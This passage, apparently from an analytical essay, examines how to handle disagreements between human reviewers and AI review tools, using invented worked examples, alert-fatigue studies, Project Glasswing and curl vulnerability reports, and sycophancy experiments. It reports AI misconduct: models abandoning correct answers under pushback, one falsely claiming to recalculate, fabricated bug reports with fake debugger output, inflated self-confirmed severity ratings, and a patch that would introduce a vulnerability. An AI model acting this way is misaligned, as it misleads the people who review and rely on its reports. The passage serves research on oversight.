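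The pattern does not prove a conflict of values, though. One comment complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The copies that focused on harm and community norms recommended removing it, while those that focused on free expression and the law recommended keeping it. Wawer and Chudziak point out that the split could also come from the missing conversation, since nobody can tell without it who "these people" are.

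The evidence for treating the two kinds of disagreement differently is also weak. Wawer and Chudziak's *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* reports an earlier test with 600 comments, in which the gap between the two kinds was not statistically significant. The simpler method also caught more of the contested comments, which matters when missing one could have serious consequences.

Wawer and Chudziak compared their method with labels from an existing dataset but have not tested it with human reviewers, so it is unknown whether it would help moderators make better decisions. For now, a team could use the simpler part of the idea and collect reasons from both the reviewer and the tool before deciding where to send a disagreement.

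### The full count

A team also needs to know how many disagreements to expect. In the invented example, if the reviewer's errors and the tool's are independent, both flag 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 680 of the faulty items and 19,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 95 of the sound ones. For simplicity, each flagged item has one finding, and two flags on the same item always match.

| Invented example | Both flag | Reviewer only | Tool only | Neither flags | Total |
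|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 680 | 120 | 170 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Sound items | 95 | 855 | 1,805 | 16,245 | 19,000 |
| All items | 775 | 975 | 1,975 | 16,275 | 20,000 |
| Share that are faulty | 87.7% | 12.3% | 8.6% | 0.2% | 5% |

The two sides disagree on 2,950 items, and only 290 of those are faulty, so someone has to examine about ten disagreements to find each fault.

When the other side has cleared an item, the reviewer's findings are barely more reliable than the tool's, with 12.3% correct compared with 8.6%. The overall shares of correct findings, 46% for the reviewer and 31% for the tool, are higher because they include the items that both sides flagged, 88% of which are faulty.

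If the team dismissed every finding that only one side raised, it would miss 320 of the 1,000 faults, compared with 200 if the reviewer had worked without the tool. The 320 consist of the 290 real faults that only one side raised and the 30 that neither side flagged. The rule would still settle 90% of the disagreements correctly, so a manager who looked only at that figure would think it worked well.

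Poor matching would distort these counts. Suppose the matching rule failed to match 68 of the 680 faults that both sides found. Each would appear once as a reviewer-only finding and once as a tool-only finding, adding 136 false disagreements. The share of reviewer-only findings that are right would appear to rise from 12.3% to 18%, and the team would overestimate how many faults the tool missed.

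### How the tool's threshold changes the load

Raising the score at which a tool flags an item reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. A standard model from signal detection theory shows how quickly missed faults rise as false alarms fall. It assumes that the scores of sound items and those of faulty items form two bell curves of equal width.

In the invented example, the tool's 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity place the centres of those curves 2.32 standard deviations apart. If *z* is the threshold's distance above the centre of the sound items, also in standard deviations, then:

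sensitivity = Φ(2.32 − *z*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. A specificity of 95% requires *z* = 1.64, so the sensitivity is Φ(0.68), or about 75%. The next table repeats this calculation for four thresholds, with the reviewer unchanged.

| Tool's specificity | Tool's sensitivity | Tool-only findings | Share of those that are right | Reviewer-only findings | All disagreements | Faults that neither flags |
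|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 3,796 | 4.9% | 816 | 4,612 | 14 |
| 90% (as before) | 85% | 1,975 | 8.6% | 975 | 2,950 | 30 |
| 95% | 75% | 1,052 | 14% | 1,103 | 2,155 | 50 |
| 98% | 60% | 481 | 25% | 1,251 | 1,732 | 80 |

Raising the tool's specificity from 90% to 98% removes three quarters of the tool-only findings but only about 40% of all disagreements. At the higher specificity, the tool also flags fewer of the items that the reviewer flagged, so reviewer-only findings become more common.

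Each step towards a more sensitive tool also adds findings that are less likely to be right. Lowering the specificity from 98% to 95% adds about 570 tool-only findings, of which one in 19 is right. Lowering it from 90% to 80% adds 1,821, of which only one in 114 is right. Whether the extra findings are worth reviewing depends on how serious a missed fault would be. Even so, the calculation favours the more sensitive tool, because it assumes that the reviewer gives the 3,796th finding as much attention as the first.

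### What too many findings do to reviewers

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem because their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

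These figures do not show that clinicians have stopped paying attention. In the invented example, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still dismiss 91% of the tool-only findings. The important figure is the share of dismissals that were mistakes, which ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed.

A high override rate can reflect poor alerts, as it did at one teaching hospital. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, of which prescribers overrode 88.2%. Pharmacists who reviewed these overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all the alerts were for a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software searched for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as heart readings.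 These problems match two of the causes above, a badly drawn rule and missing information, and urging prescribers to be more careful would have fixed neither.

Alert fatigue means that people dismiss alerts because there are too many or because too many are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. They propose looking for a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similar, fatigue is a likely cause, whereas different rates suggest that people still judge some alerts more relevant than others.

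Ranking alerts by severity can concentrate attention, but it may also lead people to ignore the lowest rank. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital system with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 96.9% of problem prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level, where 517 of 52,146 reminders had an effect. If a team expects a similar response to its least serious findings, it might as well leave them out of the queue and store them for later analysis.

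Software teams now have more items to review as well as more findings. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026 developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

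| Share of code changes that received | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Human reviewers still approved about half of all changes silently, without writing anything. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved twice as many as before. A silent approval leaves no finding to compare with the tool's, so no one can tell from the record whether the reviewer checked the code or just clicked.

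Tired reviewers are only part of the explanation. Late in the study, the company also chose to use less human review, sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Other companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Developers at the company did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

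There are signs of the same trend elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers on open-source AI projects on GitHub now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. Longer, more repetitive AI-written code could explain some of the drop.

He et al. advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and to decide in advance which changes can go without human review. Otherwise a shortage of reviewers can look like progress, because it reduces the number of disagreements. If the reviewer in the invented example looked at a random 68% of items and the tool handled the rest alone, disagreements would fall from 2,950 to about 2,000, but faults that nobody flagged would rise from 30 to about 68.

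## What evidence a finding must carry

In the invented example, someone has to examine about ten disagreements to find one real fault. How long that takes depends largely on the evidence supplied with each finding. A reviewer can simply run a failing test, but has to redo the analysis to check three paragraphs of reasoning. A workflow can therefore require a minimum level of evidence before anyone has to answer a finding.

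### The finding record

A finding record is a short form with fixed fields. The one below is for an invented code change that exports a shop's orders to a spreadsheet, 100 rows at a time.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The export leaves out the last 100 rows whenever the number of rows is a multiple of 100 |
| Location | `export.py`, lines 42–48, in version 9f3c2ab of the code |
| Evidence | A test with 200 rows produces a file with only 100; the same test passes with 199 and 201 rows |
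| How to reproduce it | Check out that version and run `test_two_full_pages`, which takes three seconds |
| Confidence | 79%, because 136 of the tool's last 172 findings of this kind were right |
| Not examined | The code that calls the export |
| What would refute it | Proof that the number of rows can never be a multiple of 100 |

The claim has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as a row count that anyone can check, rather than a comment that "the paging logic is fragile". The location includes the file version because edits change line numbers. Severity has a separate field, which should also name whoever rated it.

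Anthropic keeps a similar record for each vulnerability its models find in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the record includes the code version, the location, the steps to reproduce the bug, and separate severity ratings from the model and from the security firm that checked it. Early on, Anthropic publishes a hash of the record, a short code computed from its text. Any edit to the text would change the hash, so outsiders can later confirm that the record is the original. The record has no separate fields for confidence, what the model did not examine, or what would refute the finding.

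A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the findings marked "80%" turn out to be right. Vague wording can't replace a calibrated figure. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company ran security-focused models on its own code. The models hedged many findings with words such as "possibly", and these vastly outnumbered the solid findings. If a tool has no track record on a type of finding, its confidence should be entered as "unknown".

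The "not examined" field matters most when a judge finds nothing. Cloudflare estimates that one session of a general coding agent can usefully cover perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line codebase. If the agent reports nothing about a file, it may not have examined that file properly. Cloudflare's system makes its agents list the areas they touched but did not cover thoroughly, and sends those areas back for another pass. A reviewer can use such a list to tell which double clears are weak evidence that the code has no problems.

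The last field lists what would refute the claim, so the other side knows what to look for. If the person or tool making the claim cannot list anything, the disagreement is probably about standards or taste.

### The same record for a rejection

Suppose the reviewer rejects the export finding with this reply: "The only code that calls this function adds a summary row, so the number of rows is never a multiple of 100." The reply is wrong, although it sounds conclusive and addresses the one thing the tool did not examine. On a day with 199 orders, the summary row brings the total to 200, and the export loses the last 100 rows.

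A reviewer who had to say how to reproduce the result would have run the export from the calling code with different numbers of orders, and would probably have noticed the missing rows. The rejection is also a claim, so it needs a location, evidence and a statement of what would refute it. Finding one order count for which the export loses rows would refute this rejection.

Few rejections of AI review comments meet that standard. Cynthia and colleagues found 15,652 unresolved comments on GitHub, of which only 1,056 had any reply. They classified 470 discussions in which the author of the code change had answered. Some answers are easy to verify, such as one that pointed to an existing check four lines above. Others contain nothing to verify, such as "go home copilot", which gave the study its title. In 64 of the 470, the developer explained that the code met a project need that was not visible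 to the tool. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never closed the thread, so a team that counted open threads as rejections would have misclassified about a quarter of the 470.

Most tool-only findings in the invented example are wrong, so writing a full record for every rejection would take too long. A reasonable rule is that a rejection needs evidence at least as strong as the finding's. A reviewer can reject an unsupported argument with a one-line reason, but to reject a failing test, they should explain why it fails.

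### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

In May 2025 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, received a report of a new way to attack it. The report looked legitimate, with a proof of concept, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the function named in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

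Language models can write a polished explanation for an imaginary bug about as easily as for a real one, so the polish does little to separate the two. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that a finding is right, given the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | right) / P(evidence | wrong)

In the invented example, 170 tool-only findings are right and 1,805 are wrong, so 8.6% are right. Suppose 95% of the right findings and 90% of the wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. Right findings are then only 1.06 times as likely as wrong ones to have a convincing explanation, and 9.0% of the findings that have one are right.

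Now suppose the tool produces a failing test for 80% of the right findings and 2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 40. It then produces tests for 136 right findings and 36 wrong ones, so 79% of the findings with a test are right. This is the confidence figure in the sample record.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered law school admission questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants advised them, and in some conditions it also explained its answers. The advice improved accuracy, but the explanations did not improve it further. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

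Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people check the answer, and that most explanations don't do this. A route drawn through a maze is an exception. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard, people followed wrong answers less often if the AI also drew its route. Tracing a route takes much less effort than finding one, and people can see that a route is wrong if it crosses a wall.

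The two sets of results are compatible. People still have to read a beer review when the words "crisp" and "disappointing" are highlighted. An explanation is useful if it saves a sceptical reader work, and designers can measure how much it saves by timing people as they check both right and wrong findings.

### Evidence ranked by the cost of checking it

| Evidence | What checking it involves | How it can still mislead |
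|---|---|---|
| Failing test or machine-checked proof | Running it, then reading what it tests or proves | The result may be correct but not a fault |
| Quoted source | Finding the passage and reading around it | The quotation may be invented, outdated or out of context |
| Highlighted region | Looking closely at that region | The mark may be in the wrong place, as some AI marks on mammograms are |
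| Argument | Redoing the reasoning | A wrong step can read as smoothly as a right one |
| Bare score | Judging the whole item again | There is nothing to check except the tool's past accuracy |

A test belongs in the top row only if someone other than its author runs it. The fake debugger session was text somebody pasted into a report, though it looked like strong evidence. A team can automate this step by running every submitted test on a clean copy of the code before a person sees the finding.

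Someone still has to read the test, because it can show what the program does but not whether the program should do it. A test written with the wrong expected row count will fail on correct code.

The time a reviewer spends per fault found depends heavily on the evidence the findings carry. Suppose each tool-only finding takes half an hour to check. The 172 with a failing test take 86 hours and yield 136 faults, or 38 minutes per fault. The other 1,803 take about 900 hours and yield 34 faults, or about 27 hours per fault.

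Discarding every finding without a test would also discard those 34 faults, which may include some of the worst. A fault that depends on timing or unusual hardware can be serious and still hard to reproduce. Sending these findings to a slower queue, where they wait for a specialist or for more evidence, keeps them available without letting them crowd out the others.

Cloudflare has found that evidence helps in a similar way, though it gives no error rates. Its system deliberately raises too many findings so that it misses fewer faults. A second agent, which has a different prompt and cannot raise findings of its own, then tries to disprove each one. The company reports that findings from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took less work to accept or dismiss than those from earlier models. They were less hedged, had clearer reproduction steps and could include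 working proofs of concept.

### Project Glasswing: checking thousands of findings

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in their software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities.

Checking the findings is slow. An outside security firm, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the problem and rates its severity again. Someone then looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that people had checked 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6% as real. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them* reproduces a chart with the same date, in which 1,900 findings had been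 checked and 90.8% confirmed.

Both counts can be right, because the smaller one includes only findings that the model had rated high or critical, while the larger one includes findings of every severity.

| Anthropic's open-source scans | Rated high or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
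| Share checked | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed, as a share of those checked | 90.6% | 90.8% | 94.2% |

By the May counts, people had checked more than a quarter of the findings that the model rated high or critical, but less than 1% of those it rated lower (about 150 of 16,817). The 150 is the difference between the two counts. It is approximate because the smaller count includes a few checks by Anthropic's own staff, while the chart attributes all 1,900 checks to outside firms.

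Anthropic (2026) says on its disclosure dashboard that it prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so the checked findings were not a random sample. It does not explain in its May update how it picked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings in that group for checking. In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Echo, a software supply chain company, warns that the confirmed share may reflect only the best candidates.

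Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and David Lie had raised a broader objection before the May figures came out. Anthropic had announced that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), they replied that no outsider could tell how often the model had flagged sound code. They cited research on similar models, which found that an AI that detects nearly every real bug may also report plausible but false bugs in already fixed code.

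The later counts address part of this objection. Among the findings people checked, false alarms were rare, which would be unlikely if the model were flagging code at random. But the false-alarm rate among the unchecked findings, which is the rate Schneier and Lie asked for, is still unknown. Anthropic could estimate it to within about five percentage points by having people check 400 of those findings, chosen at random.

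"Confirmed as real" is also a broad category. Anthropic's dashboard counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm judged it real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although patches take time. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629. The outside firms had not checked 3,225 of these, and Anthropic warns on the dashboard that the unchecked findings may include false positives.

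#### Severity needs its own evidence

The model was much better at finding real problems than at rating their severity. Of the 1,587 real findings in the May group, people confirmed 1,094 as high or critical and downgraded the rest, nearly a third.

Help Net Security reports that Echo analysed 27 published vulnerabilities from the programme. The model's severity rating differed from the later rating in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. The model had rated eight vulnerabilities as critical, and only one kept that rating.

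One of the others was in Temporal Server, which runs long software workflows. The maintainers rated its severity low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. That condition depends on how people set up and run the software, and is hard to see in the source code. A record for a security finding should therefore list what an attacker needs to exploit the bug. Otherwise a team that sorts its queue by the tool's severity ratings will start with the wrong findings.

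Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally accept the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity. That makes sense because severity depends so much on how people use the software.

### What curl's maintainers received

A count of confirmed findings leaves out the burden on the people who receive security reports. Stenberg estimated in early 2026 that about one in six of curl's security reports used to be real, but that the flood of AI-written reports had cut this to one in 20 or 30. The project had asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. In early 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid up to $10,000 for a critical vulnerability.

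These measures targeted the people sending reports. Requiring every report to include a test that the maintainers can run would not depend on anyone being honest about using AI.

By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16%, while reports, almost all involving AI, were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Better tools probably explain much of the improvement, but ending the bounty may also have discouraged careless reporters. Old complaints about invented bugs are therefore a poor guide to what maintainers receive now.

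In May, curl also received a report from Mythos Preview listing five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", which the model itself had confirmed. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, of low severity. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), one of the others was an ordinary bug and three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. Even a perfect test could not have settled those three, because the code did what the model said it did. The sample record's last field would have helped if the model had written "documentation that describes this behaviour" there and then looked for that documentation.

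The same report described its coverage well. It listed the protocols, file types and other areas the model had examined, and explained why the most heavily tested parts were likely to yield few findings. It also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

A larger test came in November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

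| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were right if the claim is "there is a problem in this code", but only 11% were right if the claim is "this is a vulnerability". Some of the difference comes from curl's standard, since the project had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. An outside firm could reasonably confirm many of the 36 bugs that curl's maintainers would not call vulnerabilities. Anyone comparing the accuracy of two tools therefore has to check which claim the figures refer to.

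The completely wrong finding is the most instructive. The scanner had the problem backwards, and a maintainer who accepted its explanation and applied its suggested patch would have introduced the reported vulnerability into curl.

Stenberg now praises the AI reports for their reproducers, the scripts or files that trigger a bug. His main complaint is that each report runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. He prefers reports in which a person briefly explains the problem in the first paragraph. For the same reason, the finding record begins with the claim, stated in one sentence.

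### What developers accept

Software teams rarely check AI review comments as carefully as curl checks security reports, so they often judge a tool by how many of its comments developers act on. Cynthia and colleagues found large differences between tools on GitHub by this measure.

| Tool | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

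The tools comment on different things, so Copilot's apparent lead is hard to interpret. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with about 88% for each of the other tools. Another 20% of Copilot's concerned documentation, where a developer can often accept a change without much thought. Results also vary between studies, and Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier research in which 60 to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

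The strongest predictor of acceptance was whether the comment contained a code suggestion the developer could apply directly. Developers were less likely to act on long or complex comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) similarly found that developers addressed comments by both people and AI more often when more than half of the text was code. The paper suggests that developers can copy such code with little effort.

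Ready-made code makes a comment easier to follow but no easier to check. It could raise acceptance of right and wrong comments alike, as the explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Cloudflare let a model write its own patches and found that a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. A suggested fix should therefore come with a test that fails before the change and passes after it, and the project's existing tests should still pass.

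Acceptance is more useful for deciding when a tool is wasting people's time. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google used it to judge static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. Developers could click "Not useful" on any result, and if an analyser's rate of such clicks went above 10%, Google disabled it until its authors improved it. Google also called a result an "effective false positive" if developers saw it and chose not to act on it, even if the analyser was technically right.

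That rule would remove the tool in the invented example, because 91% of its tool-only findings are wrong. Even the findings with a failing test would exceed the limit, because 21% of them are wrong. The team would save a great deal of time but miss the 170 faults that only the tool catches. A 10% limit suits minor warnings, such as a spelling mistake in a comment, where a missed fault does little harm. For serious faults, the limit should depend on how much harm a miss would do. At half an hour per check, the 1,803 findings without a test are worth checking only if a missed fault would harm the organisation more than losing about 27 hours of a reviewer's time. A vulnerability in a payment system could do far more harm than that.

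## How each side answers the other

Once a reviewer has rejected a finding, the workflow needs rules for whether the tool replies, what counts as a reply and when the discussion ends. Without them there may be no discussion, as with most of the unresolved AI comments that Cynthia and colleagues found on GitHub. When there is a discussion, one side may give in for a bad reason. Language models often withdraw correct claims when a user objects, and people often accept wrong claims that are well argued.

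### A bounded exchange

A short exchange with four rules covers most cases.

1. The objector names the step in the finding record that they dispute and gives a reason.
2. The other side answers that step with evidence, such as a test result or a line of code.
3. Each side restates its position and its confidence, and names whatever changed them.
4. The exchange ends after two rounds, or sooner if a round brings no new evidence.

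New evidence is a relevant fact not already in the record. Repeating a point more firmly or asking "Are you sure?" does not count.

The reviewer rejected the finding that the export loses its last 100 rows because the calling code adds a summary row. The objection is good in form because it names one step that anyone can check. The tool responds by running the export from the calling code with 199 orders, and the file contains only 100 rows. The reviewer withdraws the rejection and cites that run as the reason. If the tool had apologised and dropped the finding, the bug would have stayed in the code.

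The limit of two rounds is a judgement, not a measured optimum, but experiments have found little benefit in longer arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model proposed an answer, a second criticised it and a weaker third model judged whether it was right. Removing the rebuttals after the opening statements made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. In an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI models and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. The extra rounds in both experiments consisted only of argument, so a round in which someone runs a new test could well be worth more.

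The two sides do not have to agree. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three copies of one AI model. Copies that held the minority view changed their answer 25% of the time in open discussion and 54% of the time when the panel had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. If a disagreement remains after two rounds, it should go to whoever makes the decision, with both positions unchanged.

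### Models that give up correct answers

Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user sycophancy. Perez and colleagues documented it at scale, using test questions that language models had written. Sharma and colleagues then found it in several commercial assistants and, as *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts, traced it partly to training on human ratings that rewarded agreement. In 2023 Laban and colleagues measured the effect of asking a model only "are you sure?" According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the question changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

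A figure like 46% combines cases where a model drops a right answer with cases where it drops a wrong one, which is an improvement. SycEval, a 2025 test of models on mathematics and medical questions, separated the two. *PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval found sycophancy in about 58% of cases, and that most of the changes went from wrong to right. A team therefore needs to measure separately how often its tool drops right findings after an objection and how often it drops wrong ones.

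In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both rates on multiple-choice questions. After each of the model's answers, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer, and Lee varied the reply's maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model and reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
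|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With room to reason, the models repaired far more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its accuracy before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then:

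change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

A challenge raises accuracy when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that break-even point is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Its accuracy before the challenge was 66%, so the challenge raised it.

*Not One Belief* reports the opposite for short factual answers, where empty challenges led models to drop correct answers, and neither challenging the models nor asking again corrected wrong ones. The two results may be compatible, because a model can redo a calculation or reread code but has little to work through when the answer is a name or a date. Code review is more like Lee's questions, though Lee tested only small models.

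#### Current models

The best recent evidence on large commercial models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). They replayed the same question and answer to eleven models, with and without a line of pushback. The version without pushback serves as a control, because models change some answers whenever they are asked again.

On 240 moral questions, the models that gave way to a user's contrary opinion were mostly different from those that gave way to a bare challenge. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini's answers by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge moved them by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers moved by 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Models also gave way far more on questions where their own answers already varied from one attempt to the next, although Claude Opus 5 did not move even on those. The hard cases that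 reviewers and tools disagree about probably include many such questions.

Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so these figures don't show whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or just giving in. To test this, Huang and Zhang asked six of the models to track two counters through a simple program and say whether one of the counters passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. Of the replies that showed work, 85% to 94% reached the correct answer. The model gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by a margin of 51 percentage points when the user stated a contrary opinion.

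By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. In one case, it had worked correctly through 54 rounds of the program, but when the user disagreed, it wrote that it was recalculating, showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. These two models come from the same company, so a team cannot predict how its tool will behave from who made it. The six models did not include GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the study.

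### What capitulation costs

In the invented example, the tool raises 1,975 findings that the reviewer does not, 170 of them right and 1,805 wrong. The table compares four ways the tool might respond if the reviewer objects to all of them. The last column shows the result if the reviewer then judges every remaining finding correctly, and it includes the 30 faults that neither side flagged.

| Invented example: findings the tool drops | Right findings kept | Wrong findings kept | Share of kept findings that are right | Tool's final positions that are correct | Faults missed |
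|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 1,805 | 8.6% | 9% | 30 |
| 60% of right, 80% of wrong | 68 | 361 | 16% | 77% | 132 |
| 20% of right, 80% of wrong | 136 | 361 | 27% | 80% | 64 |
| All | 0 | 0 | – | 91% | 200 |

The two middle rows differ by 68 findings, and all 68 are real faults. At half an hour per check, keeping them takes the reviewer 34 hours.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was for the rule of dismissing every one-sided finding. A tool that drops everything has the highest accuracy in the table, 91%, but a team using it misses as many faults as the reviewer would alone. Lee's break-even rule has the same weakness because it treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad.

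Bayes' rule shows how much surviving an objection should change confidence in a finding. If the tool drops 60% of right findings and 80% of wrong ones after an objection, right findings are twice as likely as wrong ones to survive (40% against 20%). If it drops only 20% of the right ones, they are four times as likely to survive. Both ratios are much smaller than the ratio of 40 for a failing test in the same example. If a tool behaved as Haiku 4.5 did on arithmetic, a finding would be less likely to be right after surviving an objection than before it.

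### Keeping the tool from giving in

Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason had no clear effect when Lee tested it on Qwen3-4B with short replies. The share of right answers the model abandoned went from 7.9% to 7.3%, which is within noise. Lee also tried to suppress capitulation by altering the model's internal activity, but wherever that worked, it suppressed self-correction too. Larger models may follow the instruction better, but a team should test that before relying on it.

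Software can enforce the rule more reliably than a prompt. The program that manages the exchange can reject any withdrawal that cites no new evidence and keep the finding open until someone provides it. For a finding with a failing test, the evidence would have to show what is wrong with the test. Suppose the tool in the second row of the table is barred from dropping its 172 tested findings, but still drops 60% of the right and 80% of the wrong findings among the rest. It would then keep about 150 right findings and 390 wrong ones, and the team would miss 50 faults instead of 132.

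The tool also needs enough room to check the objection, as Lee's figures show, and it needs to see its own working. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 either its answer alone or the answer with every step of the calculation. Pushback made it abandon a correct answer 17 to 32 points more often when it saw only the answer, but only 4 to 6 points more often when it also saw the steps. However, when Huang and Zhang planted an error in the steps, Sonnet 4.6 kept the wrong answer more often than when it saw that answer alone. The benefit for correct answers was also not clear on a fresh set of problems.

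#### A fresh instance

Another defence is to give the dispute to a new session of the model, which did not write the finding and so has no earlier answer to defend. The session receives the item, with the finding and the objection as two unsigned claims, and has to test both without being told which came from the reviewer.

Indirect evidence supports this. Huang and Zhang found that, even without pressure, models keep an answer already in the conversation more often than they would if they answered again from scratch. A new session removes the earlier answer's influence as well as the pressure to please. But the experiment did not compare a fresh instance with the original one in a real dispute, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A fresh instance of the same model may also repeat the original mistake, because it has the same training.

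A team can measure how its tool handles disagreement by replaying findings the team has already settled and objecting to both the right and the wrong ones. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) offers a useful range of objections, including a full line of reasoning, a shortened one, a bare contrary answer and a casual "Are you sure?" The test should include the kind of objection that reviewers actually write, since Huang and Zhang's models responded very differently to different kinds.

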